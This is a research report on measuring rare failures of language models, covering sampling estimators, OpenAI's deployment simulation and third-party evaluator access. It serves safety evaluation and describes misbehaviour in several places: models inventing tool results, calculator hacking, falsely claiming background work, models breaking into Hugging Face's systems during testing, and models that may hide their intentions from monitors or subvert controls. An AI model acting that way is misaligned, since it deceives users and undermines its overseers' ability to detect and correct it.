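The comparison relied on plain sampling, which is itself imprecise for rare failures. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 plain samples contain one failure on average. Even ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no failures. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by plain sampling.

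The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making things up), two failures that don't involve harmful requests. For each, the researchers used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

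Estimates that needed fewer samples made it practical to measure how much wording matters. xAI's Grok-3 wrote the 25 rewordings of each request mentioned earlier. They generally kept the request's meaning and used no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. For the riskiest rewording, which mostly substituted synonyms, the estimate was 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. So a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide even to other prompts with the same meaning.

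Steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to collect when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing them by training a copy of the model towards a condition that makes the failure more likely. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, they suggest training the copy to issue delete commands more often. A penalty keeps the copy from moving too far from the original and gets stronger when the weights become uneven.

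The method was tested on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using more than 300 events whose probabilities could be established independently. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events in that range were within about a factor of 16 of the truth on average. That is impressive for so few samples, but the events were chosen to be easy to verify, and both models are tiny by current standards.

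### Giving risky replies more chances

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from molecular simulation. Their version leaves the model unchanged. It pauses partly written replies, copies those that seem more likely to end in a failure, and drops some of the others.

Suppose 100 replies start with a weight of 1/100 each. At the first pause, 96 look harmless and 4 look risky. The method replaces each group with 50 copies drawn from it. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless copy now weighs 0.96/50, or 0.0192, and each risky copy weighs 0.04/50, or 0.0008. If five of the risky copies go on to fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. The estimate is correct on average however the tester sorts the replies, though poor sorting makes it noisier.

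The researchers sorted the replies by the model's activations early on and by the grader's score later, when there was enough text to judge. In one experiment, a small model wrote a toxic story from a given opening about once in 80,000 tries. The best version of the method needed 2.16 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Sorting by the grader's score alone did worse than plain sampling, with a gain of 0.38.

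The same calculation, using the spread of results from their run of Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt, gives a gain of about 0.6. One prompt and one small model aren't enough to show which method is better, but the result suggests that importance sampling can be less efficient than plain sampling.

The best version of the new method returned an estimate of zero in about 3% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same budget (14,336 samples) would find no toxic story 84% of the time. The method's estimates still varied widely, with a standard deviation about one and a half times the true probability.

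Liu and colleagues also used it on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For a request about illegal goods with a failure rate of 1 in 400, the average estimate over five runs of 1,024 samples was 26% too high, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 129% too high. But failures at this rate are not very rare, and 1,024 plain samples would contain two or three.

The tester can also widen the definition of a failure later and reuse the samples. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold so that about six times as many stories counted, the versions that used activations were off by only 1% to 2%. The importance-sampling methods underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because the altered models had learned to produce the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones. This could matter in practice because human readers often change their minds about borderline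 replies.

### How close the altered models come

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison so far in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled a billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million to each of 20 WildChat prompts, and searched them for seven easily recognised behaviours, including swearing, using a Chinese character and mentioning goblins. From these they made 21 tasks, in which the behaviour's probability ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They could then check whether an altered model produced the same kinds of failure as the original, in the same proportions.

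No method was both accurate and efficient. Writing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, or steering the activations, needed few model calls, but the results stopped improving beyond about 100,000 calls. The best training method was also the simplest. It collects real failures by plain sampling, then fine-tunes the model on them. It caught up with prompting and steering after about a million model calls. None of the more elaborate training methods from earlier work was more efficient overall.

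Steering never worked on 9 of the 21 tasks. It raised the rate of swearing and Chinese characters enough to pass the benchmark's minimum, but never did so for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT, regardless of how rare they were. Angell and colleagues' reduction in samples is therefore less likely to apply to every kind of failure. Steering may work best on refusals and similar behaviours that a simple shift in the activations can change. Blending the altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, helped every method Xun and colleagues tried it on.

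The benchmark's measure of mismatch also gives the approximate number of samples needed:

samples needed ≈ e^K / r

Here r is the altered model's failure rate. K is the average, over the original model's failures, of the logarithm of how many times rarer each one is among the altered model's failures than among the original's. In one swearing task, the fine-tuned model had a K of 3.1, so at a failure rate of 25% it would need about 90 samples. The best system prompt had a K of 25.1, so at a failure rate of 50% it would need about 160 billion samples, even though the original model swears once in 18,000 replies.

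With fewer samples than the formula requires, the estimate is usually too low. Xun and colleagues estimated failure rates from 960 samples per altered model. Where the formula called for fewer than 960, the typical estimate was about 7% too low. Most of the other estimates were also too low, often severely. The better system-prompt methods were off by a factor of 20 to 90 on average.

The fine-tuned model did best, with an average error of about a factor of four after nearly four million model calls. But about three quarters of those calls were plain samples from the original model, used to find failures for training. For the rarest task, with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, those samples would contain about 28 failures, and counting them would estimate the rate to within about 19%. Plain sampling is therefore better for a tester who only wants the rate, while training becomes worthwhile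 if the tester also wants many realistic failures to study.

Xun and colleagues also tried the low-compute methods on two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and the mismatch remained high there too. On the small model, they tested two behaviours that only a language model could grade, including false claims to have a human body, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these behaviours than on the main benchmark, partly because mismatches add up over longer replies. Agent runs are even longer and would probably be harder still.

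### What each method needs from the model

The table lists the access that each method requires beyond ordinary replies.

| Method | Log-probabilities | Continuing from a chosen prefix | Activations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | No | No | No | No |
| Weighted ensemble, sorted by score (Liu and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted ensemble, sorted by activations | No | Yes | Read | No |
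| System prompt that encourages the failure (Xun and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Change | No |
| Prompt search (Wu and Hilton) | Yes, with gradients | No | No | No |
| Recombining activations (Wu and Hilton) | No | No | Read | No |
| Training a copy (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on real failures (Xun and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

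The gradients in the sixth row measure how changing each input token would affect the target's score. Calculating them requires the model's weights, as does reading or changing activations, so ordinary API accounts can't provide either.

API providers have been more willing to return log-probabilities, but policies differ. In 2025, OpenAI's API could return them for the tokens a model had written and for up to 20 alternatives at each position, though not when the model reasoned before answering. Google offered a similar feature for some Gemini models. Anthropic's API did not return log-probabilities, but when extended reasoning was off, customers could write the opening of Claude's reply and have the model continue it. Support depends on the model and changes between releases, so testers should check the documentation for the exact version they are testing.

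Importance sampling requires the tester to find out how likely the original model was to write a reply that the altered one produced. An API that reports log-probabilities only for the model's own output can't provide this directly. If the API also lets the tester choose how the reply begins, the tester can supply the reply one token at a time and look up each next token among the listed alternatives. For a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, that takes 1,000 requests and about a million input tokens, costing $8 at Fable 5.2's list price without caching. This method fails whenever the next token isn't on the list, and unlikely tokens are common at the start of a rare failure.

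Hidden reasoning is a greater obstacle. For models that reason before they answer, Angell and colleagues extend their formula to use the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer. An outsider who sees only a summary of the reasoning can't calculate that probability. Hidden reasoning also obstructs the weighted ensemble, because the tester can't pause and copy reasoning that the developer withholds.

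For closed models, Liu and colleagues suggest sorting partial replies with the grader's score or a separate text-embedding model. This seems the most practical of these methods for an outside tester, if the API lets them continue a partial reply. But Liu and colleagues haven't tested embeddings, and sorting by score alone did worse than plain sampling in the story experiment.

### Running an open-weight model instead

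Testers can use all of these methods on an open-weight model. They run it on their own or rented hardware, where no developer sets rate limits, filters prompts or suspends accounts. The model can't change during the test, and others can repeat the work on the same version. These conditions let Xun and colleagues generate their billion replies, along with about ten million from the much larger Gemma-4-31B-it.

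The cost depends on how many tokens the hardware generates per second. Suppose a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour and generates 10,000 tokens a second with a small model by processing many replies at once. A million replies of 1,000 tokens then take 28 hours and cost about $83. If a larger model needs eight such processors that together generate 5,000 tokens a second, the same run takes 56 hours and costs about $1,300. The same number of replies from Fable 5.2 would cost $44,000, or $22,000 in batches. Real speeds vary with the model, the hardware and the length of the replies, so a tester should time a short run before renting hardware for days.

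At these prices, plain sampling is often good enough on an open-weight model. Sampling ten million replies from the small model would cost about $830 and measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. The estimators become worthwhile for rarer failures, larger models, or long lists of prompts that each need their own estimate.

A failure rate measured on an open-weight model can't be used as an estimate of a closed model's. Among Angell and colleagues' five models, the share of requests answered harmfully after 10,000 tries ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%, and two Meta models differed by 25 percentage points. The same wording can also affect models very differently. For a question about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest rewording was 14% for Qwen2.5-7B but about 0.15% for Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. A closed service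 may also add filters and its own instructions, and switch between models.

A tester can carry over the prompts, the grader and the software to the closed model after checking them cheaply on the open-weight model. The tester can also use an open-weight model to help choose which prompts to send to the closed one. This is importance sampling over prompts, as in Wu and Hilton's work, but the tester controls how often each prompt is drawn and so knows the weights without needing information from the API.

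Suppose a closed model fails once in 100,000 prompts, and an open-weight model flags 1% of the prompts as risky. If 90% of the closed model's failures come from that 1%, a tester who draws half of 30,000 samples from the flagged prompts can expect to find 13 or 14 failures. With plain sampling, the same 30,000 samples would give a 26% chance of finding even one. The tester can then estimate the flagged prompts' contribution to the failure rate to within about 27%.

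The ceiling doesn't improve in the same way. The other 15,000 samples will almost certainly contain no failures, but that only rules out failure rates above 1 in 5,000 for the unflagged prompts. Since these make up 99% of the population, the ceiling on the overall rate can't be much lower. With 30,000 plain samples and no failures, the ceiling would have been 1 in 10,000. Choosing prompts this way helps a tester find failures and contradict a developer's figure, but it makes it harder to show that failures are rare unless the tester has separate evidence that the open-weight model misses few risky prompts.

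## What developers can sample and what access outsiders are given

Developers can use all of these methods on their own closed models. They can also replay customers' past requests to see how an unreleased model would answer them. OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation." Williams and colleagues' study of it, which supplied several of the failure rates in earlier sections, also shows how well internal sampling predicts failures and where it stops working.

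### How deployment simulation works

The team draws user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed details that identify the user. It cuts each conversation off at the chosen message and has the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking, at high reasoning effort, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing a tool's results and claiming to work in the background when the model is doing nothing. The team uses the share of replies flagged to forecast the rate after release. Once the model is released, the team grades real replies in the same way and compares the two rates.

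The study covers about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026, including those used to check the forecasts. About 700,000 come from two weeks in March when people were already using GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 come from each of three earlier models. The sample leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI improve its models with their data. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about much professional use.

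### How accurate the forecasts were

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out retrospectively what the method would have forecast.

The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases mentioned earlier (92%), in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's difficult prompts gave the right direction in seven. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to 99.8%. Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not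 indicate a direction. The simulation's one error was on sexual content, where it forecast a fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

When the team included misaligned actions as well as disallowed content, accuracy on the larger changes was 84%. Small changes were harder to predict. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times.

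OpenAI puts the median error in the forecast rates at a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to include good and bad ones.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
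| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result, because it forecast a threefold rise that nobody would have predicted from the previous model. The last row is its worst, an underimate by a factor of 21. Nine of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, all of them too low, so such a forecast is not a safe upper limit to use when deciding whether to release a model.

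The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The results did not support this hypothesis. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. It came closer on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't use it only for those because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

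The simulation scored better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts on six of nine kinds of content. The difference was only just statistically significant at the 5% level. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

To find out why some forecasts were so far off, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference in failure rates beyond chance had to come from the software and tools around the model. These differences caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated test replies through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch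 it has since fixed.

An outsider faces the same difficulty and can't fix it. ChatGPT gives the model instructions and tools that an API customer may be unable to copy, and calculator hacking depends on one of those tools.

### How rare a failure the simulation can find

To find misbehaviour it didn't know to look for, the team also ran an automated audit of the real GPT-5.4 conversations. It calculated in advance how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for the audit to catch it. The team assumed that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. It allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to occur about 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. In a sample of 700,000, the threshold was therefore a rate of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000.

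The audit found nothing new. Its threshold assumes that ten occurrences are always enough to detect a behaviour, and the evidence for that is thin. In a retrospective check, the audit identified calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences, the threshold would double to about 1 in 17,500.

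OpenAI's stated floor for deployment simulation is lower, at 1 in 200,000 messages, partly because measuring a known behaviour takes fewer occurrences than noticing an unfamiliar one.

For a known failure with a reliable grader, 700,000 replies without a failure would put a ceiling of about 1 in 233,000 on the failure rate. An outsider could buy 300,000 samples for about $13,200, and if those were also free of failures, the ceiling would be only 2.3 times as high. In this study, OpenAI's advantage came more from having recent conversations and the model's full reasoning than from the number of samples.

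Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest importance sampling to find such failures, though it can't help with failures that old conversations never trigger.

### Simulating agents

An agent's run depends on files, websites and other things that change. A developer can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems, because the test could cause the leak or damage it was meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools by writing their responses.

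This simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. If the new model issued the same command as the old one, the simulator could repeat the recorded response. If a command needed only the code, the simulator could run the command and return the real result.

To check the realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real ending and a simulated ending to the same run and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where guessing would give 50%. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so another judge might do better. In a second check, GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in simulated runs were close to its rates in real ones.

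This experiment used data from about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. An outsider would pay about $124,000 for that many cached 20-step runs on Claude Fable 5.2, and would have no record of what real users ask agents to do.

### The same test on public conversations

To see how well an outsider could do, the team repeated the chat experiment with the public WildChat log. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new replies to 100,000 of its conversations. The misbehaviour rates in these replies differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour, it was right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to rank models on any single behaviour.

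Outsiders also usually can't see the model's full reasoning. For the misaligned behaviours, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the grader needs the reasoning much more for some behaviours than for others. OpenAI's definition of "fabricated facts" requires the model to indicate in its reasoning that a statement isn't true, and its definition of evaluation awareness requires the model to mention a test in its reasoning, so a grader that sees only replies has to guess at both.

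These results are encouraging for outsiders, because 100,000 short replies from GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,200 at the half-price batch rate. If the model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the price rises to about $22,000. Long conversations cost more because the model has to process their text.

An outsider would have to build and check new graders, whereas OpenAI used its own, which it had already validated for its system cards. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to those of other companies. Only those companies could find out, because only they can compare WildChat results with their real failure rates. Williams and colleagues encourage them to publish such comparisons.

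### Monitoring real use, and what sampling costs a developer

After release, customers generate the samples, and the developer pays only to grade them. This made it possible for Anthropic to search 481 million transcripts, as described earlier. An outsider would pay about $10.6 million to buy that many short replies from Fable 5.2 in batches. The search found four serious incidents, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts, which is far below any rate that an outside test could measure.

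Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, when it may already have harmed someone. It also covers only the traffic the company keeps and reads. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says outsiders need to check, among other things, whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use. Monitors that look for deception mostly rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

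Generating samples before release costs a developer little relative to the size of its business. OpenAI describes a one-time cost of building the simulation, after which covering more behaviour mainly takes more computing power. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, 200,000 short replies with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each would cost about $89,000, and the company's own cost is presumably lower. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that OpenAI reported in 2025, ChatGPT handles 200,000 messages in about seven seconds. Even if each test reply took ten times as much computing power as an ordinary one, the simulation would use no more than ChatGPT does in just over a minute.

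### Research credits and testing before release

Most independent researchers use ordinary accounts, sometimes with research credits that pay part of the bill. Anthropic's grants were about $1,000 in 2025. Credits don't switch off the filters or give access to unreleased models, but researchers with ordinary accounts can publish their results without showing them to the developer first.

Evaluators who test a model before its release often have little time with it. Axios found testers sharing a single capped connection, some of them for days where they once had weeks. Suppose five testers share a connection that allows a million output tokens a minute, and each reply takes 11,000 tokens, including the reasoning. In three days, each tester would get about 78,500 replies, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 26,000. In three weeks, each would get about 550,000 replies and could rule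 out rates above 1 in 183,000.

Building the test can cost more than running it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. For $50,000, a tester could buy more than two million short replies from Fable 5.2.

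Whether evaluators get a model without its filters depends on the developer and the model. According to commenters on the forum post *Model access for third-parties*, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters before release, while Apollo Research had no version of Claude Fable without the filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote there that always working with Fable's filters on would seriously harm METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

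Some evaluators have also tested models that the public can't use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. The aim was to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside these companies.

Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because a misaligned model could do harm while only the company is using it. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened well before there was a final version to test.

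### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

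METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of its first two reports after that announcement, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a disagreement Anthropic allowed to remain public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Both reports concern how much AI speeds up AI research, where the evidence reveals a lot about a company's methods,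 while a count of failures reveals less. But if a developer redacted the number of samples, readers could not calculate an interval, as with Anthropic's figures on concealment.

OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has a limited task. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from versions of the model saved during the run and read records of the model's behaviour in training. This access is unusually good for finding rare failures, because such records can contain far more samples than an evaluator could pay for.

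According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo are spending four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later models. One claim they will assess is that no model has attempted this during internal use. If Apollo read 100,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempt, it could rule out only rates above about 1 in 33,000, and only for attempts that its reviewers would recognise.

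Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access for Transluce staff to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff will see the models' full reasoning and can also read selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, and it must approve the staff. It also decides whether to grant any requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what it received.

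The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If its staff measured a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in such a model, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see the figure in the unredacted report, but the public would not.

| Arrangement | What the tester can use | Time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, with or without credits | Public models with filters, within the budget and public rate limits | As long as the account lasts | No review by the developer |
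| Testing before release | An unreleased model, often through a shared and capped connection | Sometimes only days | Set by each agreement |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access similar to an employee's | Began in October 2026 | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and has to confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
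| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with full reasoning, selected evaluations and transcripts | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

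Some outside testers are government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report by the British defence think tank RUSI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and has concentrated on national security since 2025. These institutes don't need the companies' money, but under voluntary agreements they still rely on the companies for access.

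### What the EU code and the White House accord require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers who sign it commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures.

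On paper, the code suits rare-failure testing because it covers time and resources as well as access to the model. But Hurel and colleagues point out that it doesn't define what appropriate access means in practice, and cite research that finds "sufficient access" ambiguous too. For a dangerous failure, an evaluator might consider a million samples sufficient and a developer ten thousand. A million samples would support a ceiling of 1 in 333,000 on the failure rate, while ten thousand would support a ceiling of only 1 in 3,300.

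In the United States, several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. A pledge in those terms is easy to meet, because either a permanent team that reads everything or a six-week visit would satisfy it.

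### Why developers limit access, and how evaluators answer

Developers have their own reasons to let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists confirming the company's safety claims, guarding against blind spots and making its work more transparent. Developers and evaluators disagree mainly about how much access outsiders should get.

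Hurel and colleagues examine security more closely than any other argument for limiting access. Their report, which Google funded, draws on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. It lists seven kinds of risk from outside access, including theft of the model, copying of its abilities from its outputs, and stolen login details. It distinguishes three levels of access. At the first, called black-box, evaluators see little more than the model's replies. At the second, they may also get token probabilities, the model's full reasoning, or permission to fine-tune it. At the third, they can read the weights and training data. Higher levels allow more rigorous assessment but carry more risk.

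Security is a strong reason to withhold a model's weights, but a weaker reason to limit how many samples evaluators can draw. Evaluators can measure how often a rare failure occurs without the weights, but they need a great many replies and, for some failures, the model's full reasoning. A large number of replies does help someone who wants to copy the model, and replies to dangerous requests can themselves be harmful. A developer can reduce both risks by having a known evaluator do the sampling on the company's premises and keeping the replies there. The evaluator would then need a way to check that the company had supplied the right version of the model.

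Evaluators argue that a model's replies alone are not enough. Hurel and colleagues summarise three problems with black-box access from earlier work. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their own assumptions shape which ones they choose, and they may misjudge what caused a failure because they don't know how the model was built. More samples would ease the first problem, which is partly one of budget, but the other two would remain at any sample size.

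Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets evaluators read this material and publish their conclusions. The public gets an independent judgement but can't check it, as the redactions in METR's report showed within weeks.

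Limited computing capacity is another reason to keep query limits low, because processors that run tests can't serve customers at the same time. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that prices for the best models will rise as demand for those processors grows. This reason is weak for chat tests, since a large service produces hundreds of thousands of replies in seconds or minutes. It is stronger for tests of agents, whose runs can last for hours or days.

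Nearly all of these arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator who needs access to unreleased models depends on the company that grants it. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from that dependence.

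The comments on *Model access for third-parties* show how depending on companies for access can affect what evaluators disclose. One commenter thought METR had a good reason not to reveal any special access it might have, because other groups would then pester the companies for the same access, and outside access should burden the companies as little as possible while it depends on their goodwill. Another replied that a company can refuse or ignore such requests with almost no effort, and that evaluators gain nothing by withholding this information for the company's sake. A METR employee expected METR to normally mention a lack of access in its report on the model.

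When a report doesn't describe the testers' access, readers can't tell whether the filters were on, so they can't interpret a clean result. As new embedded assessors, Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to state publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, even where they can't publish the evidence.
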